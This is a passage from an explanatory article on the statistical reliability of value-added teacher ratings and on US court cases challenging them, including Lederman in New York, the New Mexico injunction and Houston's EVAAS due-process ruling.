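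Even if Chetty and colleagues are right, their result is about averages. If ratings have no forecast bias, teachers rated 0.1 higher produce scores 0.1 higher on average, but some of those teachers may be rated too high and others too low by the same amount. A teacher with an unusual class, such as one full of recent immigrants, could therefore still be rated wrongly, even if the errors cancel out across a million children.

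### Other tests and other models

A rating should not depend much on technical choices unrelated to the teaching. In *Different Tests, Different Answers*, Papay (2011) rated the same teachers in one large urban district with three reading tests. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. Florida gave its students two mathematics tests, and McCaffrey and colleagues found that the choice of test changed the year-to-year correlations, though not in a consistent direction. Noise from individual students made up about 43 percent of the variance in scores with one test and about 30 percent with the other.

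A teacher's rating can also depend on the statistical model. *Value-added teacher estimates as part of teacher evaluation* covers 3,651 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in one of the largest US districts. The researchers varied how they adjusted for past learning, whether they used one year's students or several, and how many students counted towards each score. About two-thirds of the teachers stayed in the same performance group whichever choices the researchers made, and the rest changed groups.

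Some of these choices have no right answer. A model can compare each teacher only with colleagues at the same school, which removes the effect of a good principal or a dangerous neighbourhood. But if a school has hired unusually good teachers, this comparison also removes their advantage. Bitler and colleagues report that teachers' rankings are more sensitive to this choice than to most others, and that districts rarely compare teachers this way.

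Tests can also have a ceiling, with too few hard questions to measure what the best students have learned. If a student is likely to get 98 questions out of 100 right, the score can rise by only 2 but fall by much more. A model may allow for this on average by predicting smaller gains for high scorers, but the rating still won't reflect a teacher's work on advanced material that the test left out. McCaffrey and colleagues mention ceilings as a possible reason why scores from different tests fluctuate differently. There can be so little room near the top that a nearly perfect score lowered Sheri Lederman's rating in New York.

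### The typo in Washington, DC

All the errors so far can occur even when everyone does the calculation correctly. In December 2013, the District of Columbia's school system disclosed that its contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, had made a calculation mistake that affected IMPACT, the district's evaluation system. HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* reports that IMPACT dated from 2009 and was one of the first evaluation systems in the country to give test scores a significant influence.

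Mathematica's chief operating officer blamed the rating errors on "a very small typo" that entered the code during an upgrade, according to *This from Politico* (2014). The typo gave 22 teachers ratings that were too low and 22 ratings that were too high. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports that the district fired one teacher because of the typo and then tried to reinstate that person.

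*D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that Jason Kamras, the district's head of human capital, said the error affected only 44 of 4,000 teachers. That is about 1 percent, but only 440 teachers had a value-added score, so the error changed the ratings of 10 percent of the teachers it could have affected.

A standard error would not reveal a mistake like this, because it measures how much scores vary by chance, assuming the program works as intended. Anyone checking the average rating might have missed it too, because as many ratings rose as fell. Teachers had little chance of finding it, since the fault was in the contractor's code. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes occurred in other districts, because the only ones on record are those that somebody found and disclosed.

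### Principals' ratings and other measures of work

Defenders of value-added scores point out that districts have to evaluate teachers somehow, and that the alternatives have errors too. The usual alternative is classroom observation. Ratings from the older, brief observations looked stable from year to year mainly because almost every teacher got the same rating.

More careful observation produces better ratings, but they are still noisy. In *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, Ho and Kane (2013) had 129 observers score videos of lessons by 67 teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida. Adding a second observer improved reliability more than having the same observer score another lesson. One would expect this if some observers are habitually strict and others lenient, because another score from the same observer would be skewed in the same direction. Administrators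 also gave higher scores to teachers from their own schools than outside observers did.

A principal's rating and a test-based score can still support each other because their errors have different sources. McCaffrey and colleagues cite two studies in which principals' ratings were positively correlated with teachers' ability to raise test scores. Combining the rating and the score should reduce chance error, but it helps less when one overrides the other, as Houston's lookup tables often allowed before 2014–15.

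Performance measures in other jobs are often no more stable than teacher ratings. McCaffrey and colleagues collected results for salespeople, university faculty and baseball players, and found correlations across months or years mostly between 0.2 and 0.7, about the same as for teachers. Even for textile workers paid by the piece, whose output is easy to count, the correlation fell from about 0.9 between neighbouring weeks to about 0.55 over longer periods. *Teacher Evaluations* (Sawchuk, 2010) describes a Brookings Institution report in which a group of scholars argued that value-added scores are about as reliable as college entrance tests and the death rates used to judge hospitals.

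This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to reject value-added scores for being imperfect, but it does less to justify dismissing a teacher because of a score. A salesperson's commission is based on sales, so a lucky month still brings in money for the employer. A teacher's score is an inference about what caused the students' results, and it can be wrong even when every test score is correct.

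### Useful on average, uncertain for one teacher

On April 8, 2014, the American Statistical Association published its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*. According to NCTQ's summary, the association warned that the models measure correlation, not causation, that they don't necessarily predict long-range outcomes, and that high-stakes uses are risky. It also said that teachers account for only 1 to 14 percent of the variation in student results.

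That last figure, which critics of the ratings often quote, is the teachers' share of the variation in individual students' scores, not the accuracy of the ratings. Most of the variation comes from other causes, and averaging over a class removes much of it. In the invented example without class-wide events, teachers account for only 17 percent of the variance between individual students but 80 percent of the variance between class averages. The association did not call for an end to value-added ratings, and the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes the claim that the statement gives the models no role in accountability. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) later took a firmer position, cautioning against using the models for high-stakes decisions about educators.

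The disagreement is partly about what the scores are for. A noisy score can be good enough for a decision about a large group. If a state compares 500 graduates of one training college with 500 of another, most of the luck averages out, and nobody loses a job because of an error in one person's score. The same averaging let Chetty and colleagues draw strong conclusions from data on a million children.

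A district can gain on average from a personnel policy that misjudges many individual teachers. McCaffrey and colleagues considered a district that gives tenure only to the top three-fifths of its teachers. If the district knew teachers' true effects, the average effect of its teachers would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations of student scores. With one year's estimates, it would lose 47 percent of that gain in elementary schools and 38 percent in middle schools. With two years' estimates, it would lose about a third in elementary schools and a quarter in middle schools. McCaffrey and colleagues doubted that such small gains would help students much, even with perfect measurement.

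Suppose the invented system rates 4,000 teachers of all abilities, each with a class of 20, and that half of the variance in their effects is lasting. It labels about 635 of them "well below". As a group they are weaker, with lasting effects about 3 points below average. But about 76 of them, or one in eight, have a lasting effect that is average or better, and the scores don't show which ones. A teacher whose index is exactly −2 has about a one in five chance of being average or better. A district that took the standard error at face value would put that chance at about one in 44, because it would be ignoring class-wide events.

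## Court challenges to the accuracy of the ratings

By 2015, teachers had filed 15 lawsuits in seven states over ratings based on test scores (Geiger, Amrein-Beardsley and Holloway, *Using test scores to evaluate and hold school teachers accountable*, 2020). Much of their evidence was statistical, and some witnesses testified in more than one case. Jesse Rothstein and Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher at Arizona State University, gave evidence for teachers in Knox County, Tennessee (Big Education Ape, *Tennessee's Trout/Taylor Value-Added Lawsuit Dismissed*, 2016), and in Houston and New York. The Knox County teachers lost and the New York teacher won. In Houston, the judge rejected every claim that the ratings were a bad measure of teaching and let only a claim about the right to check them go forward.

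The courts differed mostly in the legal standard they applied. The federal judges in Florida, Tennessee and Houston asked whether a policymaker could conceivably have thought the ratings would help schools. The judge in New York asked whether the state had a sound basis for one teacher's score, and a judge in New Mexico asked whether the rating system met a standard in state law.

### Rated on other teachers' subjects

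Florida's Student Success Act of 2011 based at least half of each teacher's evaluation on students' test-score growth. The state's value-added model was designed for teachers of English in grades 4 to 10 and mathematics in grades 4 to 8. Most districts couldn't afford to develop tests and models for everyone else. A seventh-grade history teacher therefore received a score based on her students' results in English and mathematics, and a first-grade teacher received one based on the results of older students in the school.

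Seven teachers and three local unions sued. All seven teachers had growth scores far below the rest of their evaluations, and the law tied their future raises to their total evaluation scores. Even the school boards' association, FSBA (2014), argued in a brief that there was no rational basis for rating such teachers with this model. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes the trial judge as doubting that anyone would find the system fair to them, but the judge wrote that the case was "not about the fairness of the evaluation system".

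In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit agreed. Under rational-basis review, the state doesn't have to produce any evidence, and challengers must disprove every conceivable reason for the law, including reasons legislators never considered.

The state argued that the ratings might help to raise student achievement, the purpose of the Act, but did not try to show that the model could measure a history teacher's work. Good history teaching might improve students' reading, for example, and teachers whose pay depended on the whole school's results might do more for the school. The teachers' lawyers conceded at oral argument that officials could reasonably have believed that a teacher affects results across the school and that the model can detect this. The court accepted that the system had "led to some unfair results" but left voters and legislators to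 correct them.

This reasoning makes the validity of the rating almost irrelevant, because an inaccurate rating can still work as an incentive, and a state can defend it on that ground.

A measure can still fail the legal test if it has no validity at all, but slightly more than none is enough to pass. In 1972, a federal appeals court struck down a Mississippi district's use of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, to decide which teachers to hire and keep. Nobody in that case claimed that the examination could predict how well someone would teach. The Eleventh Circuit treated the Florida model differently because the teachers had conceded that it could measure "some marginal impact".

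In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee considered a similar policy. Tennessee gave teachers of untested subjects their school's overall value-added score, which made up at least 25 percent of many evaluations. Theresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Nashville, had the top overall rating of 5 for two years. In 2013–14 the school's score fell from 5 to 1. Wagner still did well in classroom observations but dropped to an overall rating of 3 and became ineligible for a bonus. Jennifer Braeuner, an art teacher in another district whose school's score also fell from 5 to 1, became ineligible for tenure for the time being.

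The teachers pointed out that a school-wide score can't distinguish an excellent art teacher from an ineffective computer teacher at the same school. Judge Aleta Trauger nevertheless dismissed their claims against the state and Nashville. Trauger reasoned that healthier students might concentrate better in other classes, and that companies often pay sales staff partly according to the whole firm's results.

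Trauger explained to readers who weren't lawyers that a legally "rational" policy need not be sensible, effective or supported by evidence, and that a court can uphold it even if there is proof that it doesn't work. It would be irrational, for example, to rate teachers by the test scores of students in Arizona or the record of Nashville's baseball team. The teachers had also criticised value-added scores for teachers of tested subjects, including their wide margins of error, but did not ask the court to rule on those criticisms.

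### The 68 percent argument

Two Knox County teachers challenged scores based on their own students. Mark Taylor had strong classroom observations, but four of Taylor's five classes were advanced and took no end-of-course state test, Education Week reported. The value-added score came from the fifth class, which had 22 of Taylor's 142 students. Lisa Trout's score came from about ten students in an Algebra II course that Trout was not endorsed to teach, according to Tennessee Education Report's *Use of TVAAS is Arbitrary and Violates 14th Amendment, TEA Alleges*. Both teachers missed bonuses of up to $2,000 a year.

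Taylor's parents knew William Sanders, the statistician who designed Tennessee's model, from which EVAAS developed. They asked him whether a teacher's overall evaluation should be based on a score from such a small fraction of the teacher's students. He answered "of course not", according to Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016).

Judge Harry Mattice found the criticism compelling but dismissed the case, mainly because the bonuses were not a property interest that due process protects. If the county owed the teachers money, they could sue for breach of contract in state court. Mattice added that the ratings would pass rational-basis review in any case, because even a "blunt tool" can be rational.

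Mattice also defended the statistics. Tennessee's index, like Houston's, had cut points at 1 and 2 standard errors above and below average, which correspond to confidence levels of about 68 and 95 percent, according to midpage's case summary, *Trout v. Knox County Board* (2016). The teachers argued that 68 percent was too low for high-stakes decisions. Mattice replied that if the case went to trial, the court could decide it "based on a 51% confidence level", so 68 percent was surely rational.

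This argument confuses two probabilities. To win an ordinary civil trial, a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, given the evidence. The 68 percent figure is the probability that an exactly average teacher's index will fall between −1 and 1. It is not the probability that a teacher with a certain score is below average, which also depends on how common weak teachers are.

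Suppose 50 of a district's 1,000 teachers are truly ineffective, with a true position two standard errors below average, and the other 950 are exactly average. If the district labels everyone with an index under −1 "ineffective", it will catch about 42 of the 50 but also mislabel about 150 average teachers. Only about 22 percent of the labeled teachers are truly ineffective, so a claim in a civil trial that one of them was ineffective would fail if the score were the only evidence. With a cut point of −2, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence, the share who are truly ineffective rises only to about 53 percent.

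Even at the lower cut point, it can be more likely than not that a teacher's lasting effect is below average, which is a milder claim. In the invented class of 20 used earlier, where half of the variance in teachers' effects is lasting, this probability is about 66 percent for a teacher whose index is exactly −1, which would be enough in a civil trial. The figure depends on assumptions about how much teachers differ and how much of the difference lasts, and its closeness to 68 percent is a coincidence.

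The confidence level also accounts only for chance error. A standard error can allow for chance variation in the scores of Taylor's 22 tested students, but it contains no information about the 120 untested ones, so no confidence level would show whether Taylor taught advanced students unusually well.

The mistake probably did not change the result, because rational-basis review does not require statistical significance. Mattice could have upheld the bonuses without mentioning the 68 percent figure. The reasoning would matter more if another court used it to decide whether a particular teacher deserved to be dismissed.

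### Three claims that failed in Houston

The Houston teachers had more at stake than a bonus, and most of them had a property interest in their jobs. They also had stronger statistical evidence than the Tennessee teachers. They argued that EVAAS ratings were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, varied widely from year to year and between models and tests, and often disagreed with other measures of teaching. The district replied that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance in teacher evaluations.

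In the 2017 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that the scores would pass rational-basis review even if all of the teachers' criticisms were right. The court also noted that Rothstein had said yes when the district's lawyer asked whether there was "pretty good evidence" that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effect on test scores. Scores can correlate with teachers' effects and still put many individual teachers in the wrong category. Such errors do not matter under rational-basis review, so the concession hurt the teachers' case more than it would have in a scientific debate.

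The teachers' second argument was that the system was too vague because it didn't show them how to get a better score. The court compared them with a Rutgers University professor who had lost a similar challenge to a rule requiring "competent teaching". A rule is unconstitutionally vague only if it sets no real standard, and Houston had told teachers that low value-added scores could cost them their jobs. The court held that a clear rule does not become vague because it is unfair or prone to error. This makes legal sense, but a teacher could know that an index under −2 could put their job at risk and still have no idea what to do differently in class.

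In their claim of unequal treatment, the teachers said that Houston made supervisors adjust their ratings of classroom practice to match EVAAS scores, a practice the teachers called "alignment". The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides for a factual dispute. It still rejected the claim, because it could not see how alignment put teachers into different classes and because EVAAS had already passed the rational-basis test.

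Aligning observation ratings with EVAAS scores would have been a serious problem for the accuracy of the ratings. If a principal lowers an observation rating because the EVAAS score is low, the district has counted the same evidence twice, and agreement between the two ratings is no longer evidence that either is accurate. However, alignment can't have been complete in 2013–14, when appraisers gave high practice ratings to 69 percent of the teachers with the lowest EVAAS level.

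### Lederman's fall from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a Long Island school district, since 1997. The state gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20 ("effective") for 2012–13 and 1 ("ineffective") for the next year. Her students' results had hardly changed. In the first year, 68.75 percent met the state standard in both English and mathematics. In the second, 61.1 percent did so in English and 72.2 percent in mathematics, about twice the state average of 31 percent.

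The state offered no way to appeal a growth score, so Lederman used an Article 78 proceeding, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies. The court sets a decision aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it lacks a sound basis in reason or disregards the facts. Lederman had to prove this, and judges are reluctant to overrule agencies on technical matters. But the court reviews the actual decision and the evidence for it, so a merely conceivable justification isn't enough. The state also argued that the case was pointless because Lederman hadn't lost a job or a bonus over the score, but the judge, McDonough, disagreed.

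Seven experts supported Lederman:

- Linda Darling-Hammond of Stanford University wrote that small classes produce larger errors and that the state tests could not measure growth in students who were already working above their grade.
- Aaron Pallas of Columbia University and Brad Lindell, a psychologist and statistical consultant, criticised the fixed shares of teachers in each category.
- Amrein-Beardsley treated the fall from 14 to 1, with similar student results, as strong evidence that the score was unreliable.
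- Carol Burris, a high school principal, reported that about a third of teachers had moved by a whole category between years. In the wealthy Scarsdale district, the share rated ineffective had gone from zero to 19 percent.
- Sean Corcoran of New York University and Rothstein both wrote that they knew of no research showing that scores from a single year were reliable.

The state's main witness was Daniel Sherman, an economist at the company that developed the model. Sherman reported that 26 of Lederman's 32 students had done worse than similar students elsewhere in the state, and that the other six had done as well as predicted or better. Ira Schwartz, an official at the education department, argued that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth, since a class can score far above the state average and still learn less than expected in a year.

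That distinction is valid, and Lederman's proficiency figures don't account for it. Sherman's figure is also hard to explain by luck in individual students' results. If each result independently had an even chance of being below the prediction, 26 or more of 32 would fall below it in only about one in 3,700 classes. But the 32 were probably test results rather than separate children, because the proficiency percentages fit a class of 18 in which most students took both tests. Results from the same child tend to rise and fall together. If there were in effect only 16 independent results, luck would produce an equally lopsided class about once in 94 times, which is not rare in a state with many thousands of teachers.

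Even if luck is ruled out, the figure shows only that Lederman's students made less progress on the test than predicted. The cause could have been Lederman's teaching, a disruption that year or a poor match between the lessons and the test. Lederman's score returned to the "effective" level in 2014–15, so whatever caused the low score did not last.

McDonough ruled for Lederman in May 2016 and gave five reasons:

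- There was convincing evidence of bias against teachers with very high- or low-performing students.
- Lederman's small class and its large share of high-performing students had a disproportionate effect on the score.
- High-performing students could not show as much growth as others.
- The state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1.
- The state placed fixed percentages of teachers in each category however well students did, which McDonough found most telling of all.

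The evidence of bias was weaker than this list suggests. Sherman also looked at the 100 teachers whose students' average past scores were closest to those of Lederman's class. Fifteen of them were rated developing or ineffective, almost the same as the 16 percent that the state had fixed for all teachers. If the model were strongly biased against teachers with high-scoring students, more of them should have had low ratings. McDonough set the comparison aside because it was not detailed enough to analyse. The ceiling on the test may have made such teachers' scores more erratic rather than lower on average, since one or two wrong answers could greatly change a top student's growth score.

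The unexplained fall in the teacher's score is a better reason. In McDonough's view, the state never properly explained how a teacher whose students had done about as well as the year before could receive almost the lowest possible score. Scores based on one small class are noisy, so large swings are to be expected, as the Florida research had shown for other teachers. The state could have conceded this and argued that a single year's score was still useful alongside other evidence.

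The ruling cancelled only one teacher's score and rating for one year. Lederman had also asked the court to declare the whole growth model arbitrary and forbid its use. But in December 2015, before the decision, the state's Board of Regents had suspended the use of these scores for employment decisions through 2018–19 and introduced an appeal procedure. McDonough therefore held this part of the case moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. Another New York teacher with an unexplained swing in scores could cite the decision, but would still have to bring a separate case.

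### The New Mexico injunction

New Mexico's teacher evaluations were among the harshest in the country. Geiger and colleagues show that about three in ten teachers were rated below "effective" in each year from 2013–14 to 2015–16. Value-added scores counted for up to half of the rating. The teachers' unions argued that the state had linked teachers to students and subjects they had never taught, and that decisions based on such data were arbitrary.

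The unions could also argue, as the plaintiffs in *Cook* and *Wagner* could not, that the evaluation system broke the law it was supposed to carry out. New Mexico law required "highly objective uniform statewide standards of evaluation", according to a briefing for the state legislature. A bill to change this wording had failed, and the education department had then introduced the new system by regulation in 2012.

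On December 2, 2015, Judge David Thomson granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until trial. The state could continue to collect data and calculate ratings but could not use them to punish or reward teachers. For example, it could not refuse to renew or advance a teacher's licence because of a low rating, or require the teacher to follow an improvement plan, according to The Santa Fe New Mexican's *Judge suspends penalties linked to state's teacher eval system* (2015). To get the injunction, the unions had to show that they were likely to win at trial, a lower standard than proving their case.

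*New Mexico Court Halts Schools' Use of Teacher Evaluation System* (Sawchuk, 2015) reported that Thomson called the system "a Beta test where the teachers bear the burden" of its inconsistent application. A beta test is a trial of unfinished software by its users. Thomson also found the system "less like a model than a cafeteria-style evaluation system", because the mix of factors was hard to determine and differed alarmingly between districts. But in the order, Thomson credited the education department with serious efforts to make the process more uniform.

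The most detailed account of the evidence is *The Beginning of the End of VAM*, a post by John Thompson, a historian and critic of value-added ratings, published by Ravitch (2015). One district used 63 tests to produce its ratings. One teacher's rating, which led to an improvement plan, used the scores of only 73 of the teacher's 160 students. Albuquerque sent the state 1,728 queries about its data. Elementary teachers there whose ratings relied more on value-added scores were five times as likely to be rated below "effective" as colleagues whose ratings relied on them less.

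That last comparison doesn't prove which group's ratings were wrong. The teachers with more value-added data may have been weaker, or the other teachers' evaluators may have been too generous. But a fivefold difference between colleagues in one district is good evidence that the ratings did not follow the uniform standard the statute required.

Thomas Kane, whose experiments with random assignment are among the best evidence for value-added scores, also testified. He said the system's error rate could be estimated on average but not for an individual teacher. That distinction mattered little in *Cook*, where the court was reviewing a general policy, but it mattered in New Mexico, where the state wanted to attach consequences to individual ratings.

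The state cited the Florida and Tennessee rulings in its defence. In Thompson's account, Judge Thomson answered that those courts had considered only whether the policies had a conceivable rational basis under the Constitution, not whether the ratings met a state law. Thomson objected to how the state had built and applied its value-added model. Education World's *Judge Puts Hold on 'Deeply Flawed' Teacher Evaluation System in New Mexico* notes that he did not reject such models in theory.

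The trial was due to begin in April 2016 (KRWG, *Injunction Blocks New Mexico Teacher Evaluation System Until April Trial*, 2015). It was later set for October 2017 and then postponed again. In a statement published by KRWG, the unions blamed the education department for failing to hand over data and other information (*New Mexico Teacher Evaluation Lawsuit Delayed Again*, 2017). After the Houston ruling, the state asked the judge to decide the case without a trial (Amrein-Beardsley, *New Mexico's Motion for Summary Judgment, Following Houston's Precedent-Setting Ruling*). The next trial date was in November 2018 (VAMboozled!, *New Mexico Loses Major Education Finance Lawsuit*), but the trial did not take place then either.

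The 2018 election for governor ended the dispute. Every candidate had serious concerns about the evaluations, and two days after taking office in January 2019, the winner, Michelle Lujan Grisham, ordered the state to stop using value-added data to rate teachers. The injunction was still in force that April, when the case passed to a new judge, but the trial never happened, according to *New Mexico Lawsuit* (2019), a post on Amrein-Beardsley's blog VAMboozled! The unions had protected teachers from the consequences of the ratings for more than three years without having to prove at trial that the ratings were wrong.

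### Which statistical arguments persuaded judges

| Argument | Under rational-basis review | Under another standard |
|---|---|---|
| The rating uses other teachers' students or subjects | Failed in Florida and Tennessee | Part of the evidence for the New Mexico injunction |
| The score comes from too few students | Failed in Knox County | Helped Lederman in New York |
| The score swings from year to year | Failed in Houston | Helped Lederman |
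| The model is biased against some kinds of classes | Failed in Houston | Helped Lederman |
| The state fixes the share of teachers in each category | Not at issue | Counted most for Lederman |
| Districts apply the system differently | Did not decide any case | Counted most in New Mexico |

The size of the error rarely decided a case. Theresa Wagner's school fell from the highest score to the lowest in a year, a change at least as striking as Lederman's, but Wagner lost. Tennessee only had to suggest how a school-wide score might encourage better teaching, while New York had to explain the score it gave Lederman and couldn't do so.

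The two most important successful arguments were also the easiest for a judge to check. McDonough could see, without choosing between rival models, that 7 percent of teachers would be rated ineffective every year, whatever happened in their classrooms. Thomson could see that districts were using different combinations of tests and data. Bias from student sorting is much harder to judge, since economists still disagree about it after years of research.

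Trauger suggested in *Wagner* that Tennessee's teachers might also have had a better case under state law than under the Constitution, which allowed the state to use a poor measure. The statute called for value-added measures with a "strong relationship to the core curriculum" in the teacher's grade and subject, and Trauger questioned whether a school-wide score could meet that description for teachers of untested subjects.

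## The Houston ruling on a teacher's right to check the score

On May 4, 2017, Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, ruled that the Houston teachers could go to trial on their claim that a teacher facing dismissal could not find out whether SAS had calculated the EVAAS score correctly. The teachers failed to persuade the court of their broader claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use. No court in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had yet considered the use of a private company's algorithm to dismiss public school teachers.

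The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, had filed the suit in 2014, and nine teachers eventually joined it. Sawchuk (2014) reported in *Houston Teachers Sue District Over 'Value Added'* that it was at least the third suit over such a system, after ones in Tennessee and Florida.

### What Houston did with low scores

In 2012, soon after it began using EVAAS, the district added a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract: "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data". That year it also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. The school board used a Teacher Gain Index of −2 as the cut point for "ineffective" and monitored how many of them left. The district also judged principals by whether it was meeting the goal.

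The district fell far short. It "exited" 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 percent of its ineffective teachers in the three school years from 2011 to 2014, and some of those teachers may have left for other reasons.

The district said it had never dismissed anyone based on the score alone, but Smith found that the record indicated otherwise. The union's president, Zeph Capo, identified 12 members whose continuing contracts the district had moved to end because of low value-added scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings. The district confirmed that it had told four teachers in writing that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for lack of student progress. It also approved severance packages for dozens of others in 2012 and 2013. The total number of dismissals is unclear. When Courthouse News asked how many teachers the district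 had fired while using EVAAS, a spokeswoman said the news service would have to file a public-information request.

### Which jobs the Constitution protected

Smith first had to decide which teachers had a property interest in their jobs. Hundreds of Houston teachers had continuing contracts, which had no end date and let the district terminate them only for good cause. These teachers had a property interest in keeping their jobs indefinitely. Teachers on probationary or term contracts had a property interest only until their contracts ended.

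This left a gap, because the 2012 policy was about not renewing contracts. On Smith's account of the law, a teacher whose term contract expired would have had no protected job to lose. But the district had also cited low value-added scores as good cause for ending continuing contracts, which were clearly protected.

The district argued that the teachers had to show an actual loss. It relied on a case in which a former district attorney conspired to murder a man, but an appeals court overturned the intended victim's award of damages because an accomplice had told the FBI before there was any real danger. Smith replied that the Houston teachers wanted a permanent injunction against using the scores to end contracts, not money, and that a realistic threat is enough for an injunction. Otherwise, a district could avoid any challenge to its scores by persuading each teacher to resign before the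 hearing.

### The drug-test precedent

In the Fifth Circuit, a teacher facing dismissal has a right to be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The circuit's appeals court set out this right in 1970, along with rights to know the witnesses' names and testimony and to have a hearing before an apparently impartial tribunal with some academic expertise. Texas law also lets a teacher bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and address the school board before it makes a final decision.

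The Houston teachers therefore had a right to a fairly elaborate hearing. They complained that they couldn't use it to challenge a low score, because they had neither the algorithm nor the data.

The teachers' main precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered the dismissal of two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth, James Banks and Harold Faulkner. In 1980, their supervisor suspected them of using drugs, and they voluntarily gave urine samples. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine in both. The controllers denied using drugs, and their lawyer asked for the samples to have them tested independently, but the laboratory had already disposed of them. The record contained no other evidence of drug use.

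The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out that the controllers could question the laboratory's director and criticise its general methods. The court held that they still needed the samples, because only another laboratory test could effectively answer the first. The FAA also argued that it had never had the samples itself. The court replied that an agency that intended to use the results had a duty to make sure the laboratory kept the samples, which the laboratory could have stored for years at little cost. The court threw out the test results and reversed the decision upholding the dismissals, but left the agency to decide whether new hearings were worthwhile.

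Smith agreed with the teachers that *Banks* governed their case. Like the controllers there, the teachers had received a general description of the method but couldn't test their own results. Smith thought their argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is a routine, widely accepted way to detect a physical substance, while EVAAS was a recent method of measuring something intangible. The district admitted that academics were still debating it.

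Smith did not discuss another difference between the two situations. A second laboratory can check the first one's result with its own equipment because both are looking for the same substance. If a statistician rated a Houston teacher with a different value-added model and got a different result, that would not prove that SAS had made a mistake, since reasonable models often disagree. To find a mistake in the calculation, someone would have to repeat it with the same model and data, so access to the method is more important here than it was in *Banks*.

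Other courts might not read *Banks* as broadly. The decision rested partly on a federal personnel rule that doesn't apply to school districts. In *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), an air traffic control specialist, Justin Grimsrud, had lost his job over a positive cocaine test. He wanted further testing, including a DNA test to show whether the urine was his. Two judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit distinguished *Banks* because the collector had divided Grimsrud's sample between two bottles and a different laboratory had tested each. They also relied on *California v. Trombetta* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that police do not have to preserve drivers' breath samples, because drivers have other ways of challenging the result. Two dissenting judges thought that *Banks* entitled Grimsrud to have the sample tested again.

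The Houston teachers had no equivalent of the second bottle, so their case was stronger than Grimsrud's even on the narrower reading. The comparison also suggests a possible solution. A school district could hire an independent firm to repeat the calculation, under a duty of confidentiality, and let teachers question the firm about the result.

### Why nobody in Houston could check a score

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. The union asked the district for them during the lawsuit and under the state's public-records law. The district refused both times, saying in part that it did not have them.

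The district also did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so, although it was paying an estimated $500,000 a year for them, according to NEPC. In 2015, AERA advised districts using value-added models to do their own monitoring of the quality of the results. By contrast, Battelle for Kids promised Houston teachers in its *Value Added Training Module* that value-added growth brought "fairness, accuracy, and clarity of impact" to their appraisals.

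Teachers could see which students the district had linked to them and what percentage of each student's instruction it had credited to them. The district said they could also see students' test scores, but Smith found that teachers could see only some of them. A district witness testified that teachers who tried to calculate their own results were "not going to come up with the same answers". Jesse Rothstein, the teachers' expert, could not reproduce the scores either, even though he had much more access to the computer code than a teacher could get. The district did not rebut this evidence.

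Disclosure is also a limited remedy. Rothstein, an economist, had some of the code and still couldn't reproduce a score, so a teacher would probably need the complete system and expert help.

The district also refused to recalculate single scores, it said, because of the cost and the effect on other teachers' reports. Smith was troubled that the district had put cost ahead of accuracy, and even more by what he called the "house-of-cards fragility" of EVAAS. If one wrong score could alter every other score, a teacher would need the data behind all of them to be sure that a single score was right.

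This is true in principle, but correcting one teacher's score usually changes the others far less than the image suggests. The argument is stronger for mistakes that affect many teachers at once, such as the typo in Washington, DC.

Smith's opinion does not identify any Houston teacher whose score SAS had miscalculated, or estimate how often this happened. This shouldn't count against the teachers, since the secrecy they complained about would have hidden such mistakes. But it means the risk of error, which courts are supposed to weigh under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, remained unknown.

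### A correctly calculated score can still be a bad measure

Smith used "accuracy" in a narrow sense. A score was accurate if SAS had followed its own method, used the right data and run properly tested software. Smith treated validity, or whether the score measured good teaching, as a separate question. That question belonged to the teachers' claim that the ratings were irrational, which they lost.

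The table shows what it would take to find different problems with a score.

| Problem | What someone would need to find it |
|---|---|
| The district linked the wrong students to the teacher | The class list, which teachers had |
| A test score for one of the teacher's students is wrong | Those students' present and past scores, which teachers had only in part |
| Data for other teachers' students are wrong | The scores of all the students used in the comparison |
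| The program contains a mistake | The code and equations, or an independent test of the program |
| The class was unlucky, or the school gave the teacher unusually difficult students | Evidence from outside the calculation, such as other years' results or how the school assigned students |

The ruling concerned the first four problems, while much of the statistical criticism of value-added scores concerns the last. In the earlier example of an invented system with 4,000 teachers, about 76 of the 635 labelled "well below" had an average or better lasting effect. If the district had removed 85 percent of the 635 to meet Houston's goal, about 65 of those 76 would probably have lost their jobs. A right to check the calculation would not have helped them, because the calculation was correct.

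If a district published all the code for the model that found teacher "effects" on height, each teacher could confirm that the arithmetic was right, but the score would still be meaningless.

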